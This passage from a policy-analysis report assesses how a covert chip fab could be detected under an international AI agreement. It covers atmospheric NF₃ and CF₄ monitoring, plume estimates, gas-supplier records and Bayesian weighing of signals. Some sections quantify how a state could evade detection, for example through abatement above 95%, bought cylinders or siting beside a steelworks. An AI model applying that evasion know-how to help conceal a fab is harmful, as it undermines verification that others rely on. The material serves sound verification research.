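Two litres of air contain about 5 × 10²² molecules. If one in a trillion is NF₃, the sample contains 50 billion NF₃ molecules, which is plenty to measure. But they are hard to keep in the trap, because NF₃ and CF₄ are more volatile than any other greenhouse gas except methane. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) describes Medusa as the only instrument shown to measure NF₃ in ordinary air. About 20 such instruments existed worldwide at the time.

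One monitoring station is at Gosan, on a cliff on the South Korean island of Jeju. It is about 100 kilometres south of the Korean mainland and 500 kilometres from Shanghai, so the wind brings it air from much of the world's chip industry. It takes a sample every 130 minutes and measures a reference gas before and after each one to correct for drift in the instrument.

### Why NF₃ and CF₄ suit the method and neon does not

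NF₃ lasts for about 500 years in the atmosphere, and CF₄ lasts far longer. Neither breaks down noticeably on the way to a monitoring station, so the concentration there depends only on how much gas a source emitted and how much the wind diluted it.

NF₃ also has a very low background concentration, now probably around 4 parts per trillion. It has doubled every five years since the late twentieth century, according to *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023), which proposes looking for the gas as a sign of industry on other planets. CF₄ has a small natural source and a background concentration of about 90 parts per trillion.

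Neon stays in the air even longer, but the reference fab would add very little to the neon already there. In the plume calculation below, its emissions would raise the neon concentration 10 kilometres downwind by 7 to 14 parts per trillion, two to four times the increase in NF₃ from a fab without abatement. The background is 18 million parts per trillion, so the increase would be less than one part in a million, which is too small for any station to measure.

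The two gases that best distinguish chip fabs from other factories are not much help to a distant station either. WF₆ reacts with moisture almost as soon as it reaches the air. C₄F₆ lasts only a day or two, though that is long enough for it to travel 10 kilometres.

### From concentrations to a map of emissions

An inversion works out which emissions would best explain the measured concentrations. It starts from a simple relation:

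y ≈ Hx

- y is the list of measured concentrations, after subtracting the background.
- x is the list of unknown emissions, one for each area on the map.
- H comes from a wind model. Each number in it gives the concentration that one unit of emission from one area would cause at the station at one time.

Arnold and colleagues calculated H with NAME, a UK Met Office model that can follow the wind backwards. For each hour, they released 5,000 imaginary particles at Gosan and traced them back over 30 days. Whenever a particle passed within 40 metres of the ground, the model counted the area beneath it as a possible source.

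A small example shows how the wind separates two regions. Suppose that on Monday, each thousand tonnes a year emitted in region A adds 15 parts per trillion at the station, and each thousand tonnes in region B adds 5. On Thursday the wind has shifted, and the figures are 5 and 20. The station measures an excess of 8.5 on Monday and 6.5 on Thursday:

- Monday: 15A + 5B = 8.5
- Thursday: 5A + 20B = 6.5
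- solution: A = 0.5 and B = 0.2 thousand tonnes a year

Real data never fit exactly, and many areas affect the station too weakly for the measurements to pin them down. An inversion therefore also uses a first guess, usually from an inventory, and looks for the emissions that minimise

cost = (Hx − y)ᵀ R⁻¹ (Hx − y) + (x − xₚ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − xₚ)

The first term penalises emissions that disagree with the measurements, and the second penalises emissions that differ from the first guess, xₚ. R and B contain the uncertainties of the measurements and the first guess, respectively, and set the weight of each term. Arnold and colleagues had little confidence in the existing inventories, so they spread each country's emissions evenly over its land. They also gave every map cell an uncertainty of 100 times its value, so the measurements determined most of the result.

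They tested the method on HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture whose emissions other scientists had already estimated. They estimated that China emitted 6,800 tonnes in 2008 and 10,700 tonnes in 2012, within 10% and 22% of an independent study's estimates. This agreement supports using the method to estimate national totals, although the margins of error were above 4,000 tonnes in both years.

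### Two answers for South Korea

Arnold and colleagues estimated that South Korea emitted 600 ± 70 tonnes of NF₃ in 2015. Liu and colleagues (*Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions*, 2024) estimated 380 ± 70 tonnes for the same year, using eight AGAGE stations and a global model. If both margins are one standard deviation, the estimates differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty.

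The use of a single station may explain part of the difference. If an inversion places emissions too far from the station, it will also overestimate them, because gas from a distant source is more diluted when it arrives. Arnold and colleagues suspected this error in their own figures for Chinese CF₄ emissions, which jumped to 8,250 tonnes in 2012, about three-quarters of the world total. Global measurements showed no such rise. A second station on the other side of the source region would make this error less likely.

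Their Korean NF₃ figures also imply a rise of about half between 2014 and 2015. Chip production did not grow nearly that fast, so the lower estimate for 2015 seems more believable. The two estimates differ by 220 tonnes, the amount 490 reference fabs would emit without abatement.

### Emissions per wafer look higher than the defaults

The Korean totals allow a rough check on the earlier estimate for the reference fab. South Korea had about 20% of the world's wafer capacity, so it processed perhaps 1.3 million square metres of silicon in 2015, as much as 158 reference fabs. Dividing the national emissions by that number gives:

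- 600 tonnes ÷ 158 ≈ 3.8 tonnes of NF₃ per reference fab
- 380 tonnes ÷ 158 ≈ 2.4 tonnes

The default factors gave only 450 kilograms, even assuming no abatement. Display factories and leaks from NF₃ production must account for some of the difference, so 2.4 to 3.8 tonnes is best taken as an upper range. Still, the defaults are probably too low. Before 2018, the best estimates of world NF₃ emissions from industry data were only about 35% of those from atmospheric measurements.

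CF₄ measurements also suggest that abatement works less well than companies assume. *Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) From East Asia* (Kim et al., 2021) used data from Gosan for 2008 to 2019 and found large gaps between measured and reported emissions in Japan and South Korea. These countries smelt very little aluminium, so the unreported gas probably came from electronics factories. An undeclared fab with average equipment might therefore be easier to detect than the defaults imply.

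### China's rising NF₃ emissions

Liu and colleagues estimate that world NF₃ emissions grew from 1,930 tonnes in 2015 to 3,380 in 2021. China's rose from 930 to 1,530 tonnes, and South Korea's from 380 to 650. The growth is detectable in the air, but the figures combine emissions from making chips, solar cells and displays. Liu and colleagues expect displays in particular to push emissions higher.

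The fastest reported growth in emissions is in southeastern China. In *Emissions of Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Southeastern China*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) used frequent measurements from Shenzhen to estimate emissions for 2021 to 2023. NF₃ emissions nearly doubled, reaching 940 tonnes a year (range 690 to 1,250). They consider the expansion of the chip industry the likely cause.

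It is doubtful that new chip fabs are the main cause of the rise. Growth of 40% a year implies that emissions rose by about 460 tonnes in two years. At 450 kilograms per fab, that would take more than 1,000 new reference fabs without abatement, which would process more silicon than all the world's chipmakers. Even at the higher Korean rate, it would take 120 to 190 fabs, processing a total of 1.2 to 1.9 million wafers a month. New display factories, less effective abatement or leaks from gas producers could more easily explain the rise, so it is almost certainly not evidence of undeclared fabs.

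### Smelters and gas plants

CF₄ is more prone to false alarms because most of it comes from aluminium production. In *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, An, Prinn and colleagues (2024) used measurements from nine stations inside the country and found that its CF₄ emissions rose from 4,700 tonnes in 2012 to 8,300 tonnes in 2021. Nearly half of the increase came from the thinly populated northwest, where most of China's new smelters are. Earlier estimates relied on Gosan, which receives little usable signal from so far west.

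The ratio of C₂F₆ to CF₄ helps to separate smelters from fabs. Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*, followed plumes from two Australian smelters and found 0.10 kilograms of C₂F₆ for every kilogram of CF₄. Air from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had ratios of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.34, with a weighted average of 0.40. If s is the share of a region's CF₄ that comes from electronics, then:

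ratio = 0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s

An and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.28 in eastern China, which gives s = 60%. Using the Japanese ratio instead of the average gives 44%, and using the Taiwanese ratio gives 75%. The method can therefore show that a region has a large electronics industry but cannot measure that industry precisely.

It would work even less well for a modern fab. The high ratio dates from 2008 to 2010, when more fabs still cleaned their chambers with C₂F₆. The CF₄ from NF₃ cleaning and exhaust burners comes with little C₂F₆, so a modern fab's emissions could look much like those of a small smelter.

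NF₃ leaks from the plants that make it, though it does not come from smelters. Arnold and colleagues found a patch of high NF₃ emissions on South Korea's southeast coast, where there is an NF₃ production plant at Ulsan. Their strongest CF₄ signals were in the northwest, and they attribute these to chipmaking. A producer that sold 10,000 tonnes of NF₃ a year and lost 1% of it would emit 100 tonnes, as much as 220 reference fabs without abatement. To interpret a map of NF₃ emissions, inspectors would need a list of gas plants as well as declared fabs.

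C₄F₈, used to etch deep holes, has a similar weakness. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases* that its emissions in southeastern China were about five times as high in winter as in spring and autumn. Fabs run all year, so they are unlikely to cause such a large swing. Chen and colleagues suggest that chemical plants using the refrigerant HCFC-22 as a raw material may be responsible.

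### One fab against the margins of error

The table compares the published uncertainties with the reference fab's emissions before abatement, which are 450 kilograms of NF₃ and 925 kilograms of CF₄ a year. The CF₄ figure covers only chamber cleaning, so etching would add to it. The studies define uncertainty differently, so the last column is approximate.

| Gas and place | Source | Emissions (tonnes a year) | Reference fabs needed to equal the margin |
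|---|---|---|---|
| NF₃, South Korea, 2015 | Arnold and colleagues | 600 ± 70 | 160 |
| NF₃, South Korea, 2021 | Liu and colleagues | 650 ± 100 | 220 |
| NF₃, China, 2021 | Liu and colleagues | 1,530 ± 200 | 440 |
| NF₃, southeastern China, 2023 | Chen and colleagues | 940 (690–1,250) | 620 |
| CF₄, South Korea, 2015 | Arnold and colleagues | 360 ± 110 | 120 |
| CF₄, China, 2021 | An and colleagues | 8,300 (7,700–8,900) | 650 |

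At the higher Korean rate of 2.4 to 3.8 tonnes per fab, it would take 18 to 29 fabs to equal the smallest NF₃ margin, which is still far more fabs than a state would need for a secret programme.

Looking at a single map cell instead of a whole country does not solve the problem. Arnold and colleagues' smallest cells cover about 3,300 square kilometres, an area that could contain a whole cluster of fabs. *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions* (Püschel, Vojta and colleagues, 2025) combines data from 52 stations, but it maps the whole world, so its smallest cells cover about 10,000 square kilometres at Korea's latitude. Both inversions produce one average for each year, so a fab that started in October would add only a quarter of its full-year emissions to that year's figure.

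Better instruments would help less than better wind models. AGAGE stations can measure CF₄ to within about 0.15%, or 0.14 parts per trillion. Püschel and colleagues had to assume an error of 2 parts per trillion for each measurement, about 15 times as large, mainly because their model does not reproduce the wind exactly.

The network also depends on governments sharing their data. The Chinese stations that An and colleagues used supplied measurements only up to 2021, so Püschel and colleagues had fewer observations for 2022 and 2023. Their station list also shows no Gosan data after 2019. A state that wanted to hide a fab could stop publishing measurements from its territory, although that might attract attention.

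Top-down estimates are much better suited to checking large industries. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment, part of the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* puts world emissions at 14,000 tonnes in 2023, about five times what countries had reported for 2021. The gap was obvious because the gas came from a large industry, with total emissions about 31,000 times the reference fab's NF₃ emissions before abatement.

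### The plume from the reference fab

Close to a fab, the gas has had little time to spread, and a simple calculation gives the concentration in the middle of the plume:

concentration = Q ÷ (u × A)

- Q is the emission rate.
- u is the wind speed, taken here as 5 metres a second.
- A is the effective cross-section of the plume.

For an overcast day over open country, standard formulas give a plume spread of about 570 metres sideways and 150 metres upwards at 10 kilometres downwind. Multiplying these two distances together and then by π gives a cross-section of 0.27 square kilometres. At 100 kilometres, the gas will have mixed through roughly the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere and spread to an effective width of 25 kilometres, so the cross-section is about 25 square kilometres.

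For the reference fab's NF₃ without abatement:

- 450 kg a year ≈ 0.0143 grams a second
- at 10 km: 0.0143 ÷ (5 × 270,000) ≈ 10.6 billionths of a gram per cubic metre
- one part per trillion of NF₃ is about 3 billionths of a gram per cubic metre
- 10.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.5 parts per trillion

This would nearly double the NF₃ in the air. At 100 kilometres, the increase would be only about 0.04 parts per trillion, or 1% of the background. The table shows the same calculation for the abatement levels used earlier.

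| Emissions from the reference fab | Kilograms a year | Increase at 10 km (parts per trillion) | Increase at 100 km (parts per trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF₃, no abatement | 450 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| NF₃, typical abatement | 104 | 0.8 | 0.009 |
| NF₃, very good abatement | 9 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| NF₃, at the Korean rate | 2,400–3,800 | 19–30 | 0.2–0.3 |
| CF₄, no abatement | 925 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| CF₄, typical abatement | 281 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
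| CF₄, very good abatement | 55 | 0.35 | 0.004 |

Weather could change the 10-kilometre figures by a factor of ten in either direction. On a clear, still night the plume stays shallow and concentrated, while on a sunny afternoon rising air dilutes it quickly. Hills and buildings would add to the error. The calculation can show whether detection is plausible, but one measurement would not be enough to determine how much the fab emits.

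### How much abatement hides it

An inspector would compare air from downwind of the site with air from upwind. If the laboratory can measure NF₃ to within 1%, or 0.04 parts per trillion, the error in the difference between the two samples is 0.057 parts per trillion. For a reliable detection, the difference should be at least three times that, or 0.17 parts per trillion. For CF₄, with an error of 0.14 in each sample, the threshold is about 0.6.

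The fab would have to emit 22 kilograms of NF₃ a year to reach this threshold at 10 kilometres. Its NF₃ therefore becomes undetectable in one pair of samples once abatement destroys about 95% of the NF₃ that leaves the chambers. For CF₄, the limit is about 90%. Typical abatement, which removes 77% of the NF₃ and 70% of the CF₄, would leave both gases detectable.

If the estimates from Korea are right, hiding a fab would be harder. A fab that emitted 2.4 to 3.8 tonnes of NF₃ a year would have to destroy more than 99% of it to get below 22 kilograms. Cleaning with on-site fluorine would eliminate the NF₃ emissions, but not those of the etching gases.

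At 100 kilometres, one pair of samples would detect a fab only if it emitted at least 2 tonnes of NF₃ a year. Based on the default factors, the reference fab would emit less than that even with no abatement.

Emissions from other factories make it harder to identify a fab at either distance. The large display factory described earlier, which emits about 13 tonnes of NF₃ a year, would add about 1 part per trillion to air 100 kilometres away. That is more than the reference fab with typical abatement would add at 10 kilometres. If the display factory's plume reached the downwind sample but missed the upwind one, the difference between the samples could easily look like a fab's emissions.

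### Satellites and mobile measurements

Satellites already find individual methane leaks, but those are far larger than a fab's NF₃ emissions. The Canadian company GHGSat detected 17,873 methane plumes by satellite in 2025, according to SpaceQ's *GHGSat 2025 report reveals widespread methane emissions and reporting gaps*, which puts the threshold for a "super-emitter" at 100 kilograms an hour. Without abatement, the reference fab emits about 51 grams of NF₃ an hour, roughly 2,000 times less than that threshold.

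Instruments that identify gases by their infrared absorption can measure more substances, but small sources are hard to detect with them. Slides by Coheur (2025) on the European satellite instrument IASI show that mapping individual sources of ammonia required averaging ten years of data, even though ammonia is plentiful near fertiliser plants and large farms. The reference fab would raise the total amount of NF₃ in the air above one of IASI's 12-kilometre ground spots by only about 0.3%.

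No one seems to have published measurements of NF₃ taken outside an individual fab from a vehicle or aircraft. Recent projects have focused on other parts of the problem. Jeong (2026), in *Real-Time Monitoring and Quantification of Fluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Semiconductor/Display Manufacturing*, proposes a simple analyser for CF₄ and NF₃ at chip and display plants, which could help inspectors measure emissions at declared fabs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Application of a Cryogenic Preconcentration System*, built a Korean system that analyses air collected in canisters. It has measured about ten halogenated gases so far, and the examples they name are refrigerants and older ozone-depleting gases.

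Canisters are probably the most practical choice near a suspected fab. A person can fill one in minutes and send it to a laboratory, so nobody has to move a Medusa into the field.

### What extra stations would add

More stations make it easier to locate sources that nobody has reported. *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions* used data from 22 European sites for 2020 to 2023 and found significant SF₆ emissions in southern Germany. The official inventory attributes a major part of the country's emissions to the disposal of soundproof windows, but the measured pattern did not fit that explanation well. Stations also measure emissions that companies conceal, which inventories cannot include.

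Finding one fab anywhere in a large country would take an enormous network of monitoring stations. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers about 31,000 square kilometres, so China would need more than 300 stations to put every possible site within 100 kilometres of a station. Most of those stations would still be too far from a fab to detect it. Reducing the distance to 10 kilometres would take more than 30,000 stations.

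A few extra stations would be more useful around an area that inspectors already suspect. They could run for months, sample air arriving from several directions and show whether emissions continued at night and at weekends, as a fab's would. They could also measure emissions from nearby display factories and gas plants, so that an inversion would be less likely to assign those emissions to the wrong place.

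### Sampling near a suspected site

At 10 kilometres the plume is only about 2 kilometres wide, so one badly placed canister could miss it. Inspectors could place several in a line across the wind, with others upwind, and repeat the exercise on different days. If they collected 100 useful pairs of upwind and downwind samples, random errors would shrink by a factor of ten and the threshold would fall from 0.17 to 0.017 parts per trillion, enough to reveal about 2 kilograms of NF₃ a year. The fab would then need abatement above 99.5% to avoid detection. One Medusa would need about 18 days to analyse the 200 samples. This is the best case, because averaging would not remove errors caused by nearby factories.

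Moving closer would help more than collecting more samples. At 1 kilometre, the plume is about 30 times as concentrated, so even the 9 kilograms a year from a fab with very good abatement would add about 2 parts per trillion. A state is unlikely to let foreign inspectors get that close unless an agreement gives them the right.

C₄F₆ might also be worth looking for at these distances. Because it breaks down within days, its background concentration should be close to zero. If a fab emitted 100 kilograms a year, the concentration 10 kilometres downwind would be about 0.35 parts per trillion. Few other industries use the gas, so finding it together with NF₃ would be much stronger evidence of a fab than finding NF₃ alone. Nobody seems to have tried measuring it near a fab, and good abatement would reduce this signal too.

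Gas released from a single point can still be measurable hundreds of kilometres away. In November 2024 and April 2025, Müller, Vollmer and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Regional Halocarbon Emissions*, released two harmless tracer gases at one location in Seoul. They detected both in samples taken 138 and 320 kilometres away, and at Gosan, 490 kilometres away. But they chose gases that are almost absent from the air, waited for favourable winds and knew when to sample. Inspectors looking for NF₃ from an unknown site would have none of these advantages.

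Once a site is known, a tracer can also correct for the weather. Rust, Vollmer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions*, tested this at a Dutch factory that makes fluorinated plastics. They released a known amount of tracer beside the factory and measured both the tracer and the factory's gases at a tall tower 22 kilometres away. Since the wind diluted them equally, the calculation did not need a wind model:

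factory emissions = tracer released × excess of factory gas ÷ excess of tracer

The factory emitted more HFC-23 than it had reported, although the amount was still low, according to analytica-world's *Greenhouse gas HFC-23*. Inspectors could use the same tracer method to check abatement at a declared fab. At a suspected site, they would have to release the tracer close to the building, and if they could get that close, they might also be able to inspect the exhaust directly.

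## Supplier records, site inspection and combined signals

Air samples can show that some factory in an area releases NF₃, but the companies that deliver the gas know which factory receives it, how much it receives and when deliveries began. Inspectors would get this information only if an agreement required suppliers to provide it. They would also have to combine records from many companies, because no single supplier has records of everything that enters a modern fab.

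### What a gas supplier knows

The company that runs the air separation unit has the longest record of a fab. Jackson told ChinaTalk that nobody builds a competing unit next door, so one company measures the fab's nitrogen around the clock for as long as the supply contract lasts. It also learns about the fab early, because nitrogen must be flowing before production can begin. Nitrogen use is a poor guide to output, but the contract alone would show that someone was building a plant that needed a lot of very pure nitrogen.

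Specialty gas records follow production more closely, but they are scattered among many companies. Jackson describes one-year contracts that roll over if nothing goes wrong. A supplier that improves its quality may get two years, but never ten. Twenty years ago, Linde, Air Products or Air Liquide could supply almost everything a fab needed. A fab in Taiwan now buys from at least four or five other countries. An operator trying to hide its activity could also buy each gas from a different company under a different name. The NF₃ supplier might then believe it was serving a solar factory, and the WF₆ supplier a research laboratory. An inspectorate that collected sales records for both gases by delivery address would see that they were going to the same site.

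The first trace of a new fab may be a request for gas samples. Jackson explains that the makers of process machines write recipes specifying each gas and its purity, and guarantee the result on that basis. A new fab has to find suppliers that meet the specifications and then qualify their gas. An agreement could require suppliers to report sample requests from companies they did not know. However, a state with a declared fab could test the gas there and use the results at an undeclared one, so no unfamiliar company would contact the supplier.

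Cylinder returns can show whether a fab is using gas or stockpiling it, which customs data cannot. Suppose each cylinder holds 20 kilograms of NF₃ and goes back with 10% of the gas still inside. The reference fab uses 25 tonnes a year, so it would return about 1,390 cylinders, or 27 a week. If it received 40 a week and still returned 27, its stock would grow by nearly 7 tonnes in six months, and the supplier would notice the missing cylinders. The operator could avoid detection this way by buying the cylinders. At $50 each, a year's worth would cost only $70,000.

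A supplier's records may also trace gas only as far as a distributor's warehouse. US checks on arms exports could be a model for tracing it further. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the Blue Lantern programme, in which US officials check a sale before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Similar checks would be more practical for WF₆ than for NF₃, because NF₃ also goes to many display and solar factories that officials would have to visit.

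Chipmakers would probably object to sharing these records. A full list of a fab's gases and quantities reveals much about its process, and Jackson says TSMC has thousands of people improving its tools and recipes. Baker found that negotiators on nuclear verification faced similar pressure to protect commercial secrets. Quarterly totals for a few gases, which inspectors would keep confidential, would reveal much less than complete delivery records.

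### What is visible from outside

An air separation unit is the easiest part of the gas supply to see. Its tower is 30 to 40 metres tall, with large compressors beside it, and nobody can move it once it is built. The number of towers may be a rough guide to the number of fabs. According to Jackson, when TSMC builds a cluster of three fabs, it typically gives each major gas company one or two of the air separation units.

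But steelworks, refineries, chemical plants and glassmakers also have such towers, because they use oxygen or nitrogen in bulk, and gas companies run separate units to fill road tankers. The surroundings help an analyst tell them apart, since a steelworks has furnaces and a refinery has storage tanks and flare stacks. A tower beside a large, plain building with none of these is more likely to serve a chip factory, though it could also serve a display factory.

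A state could avoid building a new tower by putting the fab next to an existing steelworks. Even the smallest air separation unit worth equipping for rare gases takes in air containing about 114,000 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. That is more than 20 times the 5,000 cubic metres an hour assumed here for the reference fab, so the steelworks could supply it, although the nitrogen might need further purification. The pipe would run underground, as it does at ordinary fabs.

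The same steelworks could supply the neon. About 23,000 cubic metres of neon pass through a unit of that size each year, 40 to 80 times what the reference fab's lasers use. Analysts who rule out every tower at a steelworks as a sign of a fab would therefore overlook some of the most convenient places to hide one.

Other outward signs are weaker. The weekly delivery of 27 NF₃ cylinders would fit on one lorry. An accident is unlikely to expose the site, because the world's fabs together have almost no reportable gas incidents in a year, according to Jackson.

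### Gas accounts kept fab by fab

American practice shows that commercial fabs can keep detailed gas accounts. Subpart I of the federal greenhouse gas rules, 40 CFR Part 98, requires an electronics factory to report if its emissions, calculated with default factors and no abatement, reach the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At the default of 1 kilogram of C₂F₆ per square metre, the reference fab would emit 8.5 tonnes of that gas, equivalent to about 94,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and well above the threshold.

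The rule starts from the stock account described earlier. A year's NF₃ account for the reference fab might look like this:

- opening stock: 2.0 tonnes
- purchases: + 28.3 tonnes
- closing stock: − 2.5 tonnes
- gas sent back in returned cylinders: − 2.8 tonnes
- gas used: 25.0 tonnes

The gas left in returned cylinders is the least certain entry if the fab assumes a figure instead of weighing them. If the true share were between 5% and 15%, rather than 10%, the returned gas would be between 1.4 and 4.2 tonnes and the fab's use between 23.6 and 26.4 tonnes, an error of about 6% either way. Weighing each cylinder to within 0.2 kilograms would limit the error to about 1%, even if every reading were wrong in the same direction.

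Measurement accuracy matters most at a large declared fab that might be supplying a hidden one. At a fab that uses 250 tonnes of NF₃ a year, an error of about 6% is 14 tonnes, more than half of what the reference fab would need. Weighing the cylinders reduces the error to about 3 tonnes.

Better weighing would not stop a dishonest operator, who could send full cylinders to another site and record the gas as used. The cylinders would come back empty and the account would balance, so the supplier would see nothing unusual. Inspectors would need a second measure of consumption from inside the fab. The machines already control the flow of gas into each chamber, so their logs could provide this measure if inspectors had some protection against altered files.

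The fab's record of gas used is more valuable for verification than the emissions it calculates from that record. The calculated emissions are much less certain because they also depend on assumptions about plasma and abatement.

### Will American reporting survive?

The American duty to report may soon end. In September 2025, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to drop 46 of the programme's 47 source categories, including facilities and suppliers, after the 2024 reporting year. EPA argued that no statute required it to collect the data outside the petroleum and natural gas sector. Manufacturing Dive lists electronics manufacturing among the categories that would stop reporting.

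EPA has since postponed reporting twice without deciding on the rest of its proposal. In February 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October. On 8 October, EPA (2026) moved it again, to 10 March 2027. Fabs were therefore still required to report that month, but had not yet had to submit their 2025 figures.

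A repeal of EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme would probably be challenged in court. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), many companies asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme, some because they need the data to satisfy foreign governments. The law firm says any litigation could take years.

State rules in California, Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington would preserve some of the reporting, because they are written so that a federal repeal would not affect them. New York expects its first reports in June 2027, although Iowa and Missouri are challenging its rule. Arizona and Texas, which have some of the country's largest fabs, do not appear in Beveridge & Diamond's survey of state programmes. A federal repeal could therefore end public reporting at the sites where American chip production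 is growing fastest.

Figures from the surviving programmes would not be directly comparable either. New York converts each gas to its carbon dioxide equivalent using its warming effect over 20 years, while California and the federal programme use 100 years. Inspectors would do better to compare the kilograms of each gas.

Losing supplier reports would also matter, because a hidden fab will not file a report but its supplier might. If suppliers recorded selling 1,000 tonnes of NF₃ in a country and all the declared users recorded buying a total of 950 tonnes, inspectors would know that 50 tonnes had gone elsewhere. An agreement could require suppliers to report their sales, whatever happens to the American programme.

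### What verification proposals recommend for fabs

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements rely mainly on monitoring machines, buildings and people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that states register their chip factories and document each transfer of chips and components, and that inspectors visit the fabs, interview employees, audit stocks and install cameras. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, and tracking EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. The paper also suggests monitoring the hundreds to thousands of experts with the skills to develop AI or to design and make AI chips. It leaves open whether tracking materials would be worthwhile.

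Wasil and colleagues propose estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. Actual output can be well below that maximum because some chips need more exposures than others. At the typical laser use assumed earlier, 20 machines could expose about 20,000 wafers a month for a chip that needs 40 exposures, or 10,000 for a chip that needs 80. Gas accounts would not reliably distinguish these cases, because the more complex chip also needs more etching and cleaning gas per wafer. Counting the blank wafers entering the fab would work better.

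Wasil and colleagues suggest using satellite images, heat measurements, financial intelligence and customs data to find undeclared sites. Their customs method covers critical hardware, equipment and "raw materials", but they name no gases. They warn that a state could evade this method by making its own chips or using older ones. Suspicious findings could lead to short-notice inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors also review a plant's records.

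Baker's nuclear cases include two closer parallels to gas monitoring. One is procurement monitoring, which Baker lists among the methods that can reach beyond declared facilities. The other is the nuclear test ban's network of 300 stations, which detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from explosions. Fabs are harder to detect this way because hundreds of ordinary factories release NF₃ every day, whereas a nuclear test is rare and leaves distinctive particles.

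Baker also recommends starting with a limited verification system that states can strengthen quickly when the political will exists. In nuclear arms control, each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. Gas accounts would suit this approach because many fabs already keep them and inspectors could begin with one or two gases.

### Is gas monitoring redundant?

There is a good case that gas monitoring would add little. An inspector who gets inside a building can recognise a lithography machine without gas records. Machines are also scarcer than gases and come from fewer suppliers. The nuclear precedent suggests that intelligence agencies would find a secret site before routine accounting did.

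False alarms also use up inspections, which are limited. The New START treaty, which restricted American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. With the same quota, inspectors would need almost three years to visit the 50 legitimate sites that the indicator in the first section wrongly flagged, and they would have no inspections left for better leads during that time.

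The case for gas monitoring is that machine tracking becomes less reliable as DUV machines spread, while a fab needs gas for as long as it runs. Even after an operator empties a building, purchase records and tonnes of fluoride waste could show that a fab once operated there.

Gas supply also increases the number of people who could report a hidden fab. A fab needs about 60 chemicals, so drivers, cylinder fillers and laboratory staff at several other companies may know about it. This makes it harder for a state to protect the secret by keeping the organisation small, a method Wasil and colleagues describe. Rewards might persuade some of these people to talk. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from a $415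 million settlement.

Gas monitoring adds less to equipment tracking if both fail in the same places. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will make up for one another's weaknesses. These methods might not do so in China, which makes both DUV machines and most of the gases, so its domestic industry would weaken both methods. But a smaller state that had smuggled in second-hand machines would still have to import gas every year, and those purchases might reveal a fab whose machines nobody had traced.

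Gas monitoring is therefore hard to justify as a separate system for searching a country like China. It makes more sense as an addition to inspections of declared fabs, where the records already exist, and as a check on states that import their gases.

### What one signal proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence on a probability. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that a particular industrial site is an undeclared fab. They then find an anomaly in its gas purchases. Assume, for illustration, that such an anomaly would appear at 80% of undeclared fabs (the hit rate) and at 5% of other sites (the false alarm rate). The new probability is:

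(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

The anomaly makes a fab 14 times as likely, but the site is still probably something else.

The calculation is easier with odds:

new odds = old odds × hit rate ÷ false alarm rate

The starting odds are 1 to 99. The gas anomaly multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, giving 16 to 99, which is again a probability of 14%.

Now suppose that satellite images show a new air separation unit at the site, and that 90% of undeclared fabs would have one, compared with 10% of other sites. If the two signals were independent, this second signal would multiply the odds by another 9, to 144 to 99, a probability of 59%.

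### When two signals have the same cause

The 59% is too high if a new display plant could explain both signals. Such a plant buys NF₃ and needs a lot of nitrogen, so a site that produces one false alarm is likely to produce the other. Suppose that 5% of the sites without a fab are new display plants, and that these show each signal as often as a fab does. The overall false alarm rates can stay at 5% and 10%:

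| Sites without a fab | Share of these sites | Gas anomaly | New tower | Share of all these sites showing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New display plants | 5% | 80% | 90% | 3.60% |
| Other sites | 95% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.06% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 10% | 3.66% |

About 3.66% of these sites show both signals, and nearly all of them are display plants. That is about seven times the 0.5% that multiplying 5% by 10% would give. About 72% of undeclared fabs would show both signals, so together the signals multiply the odds of a fab by 0.72 ÷ 0.0366 ≈ 20, instead of the 144 implied by the 0.5% figure. The probability of a fab is then 17%, barely more than after the gas anomaly alone.

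The starting probability matters just as much:

| Starting probability | After the gas anomaly | After both, if independent | After both, allowing for display plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 13% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 59% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 94% | 69% |

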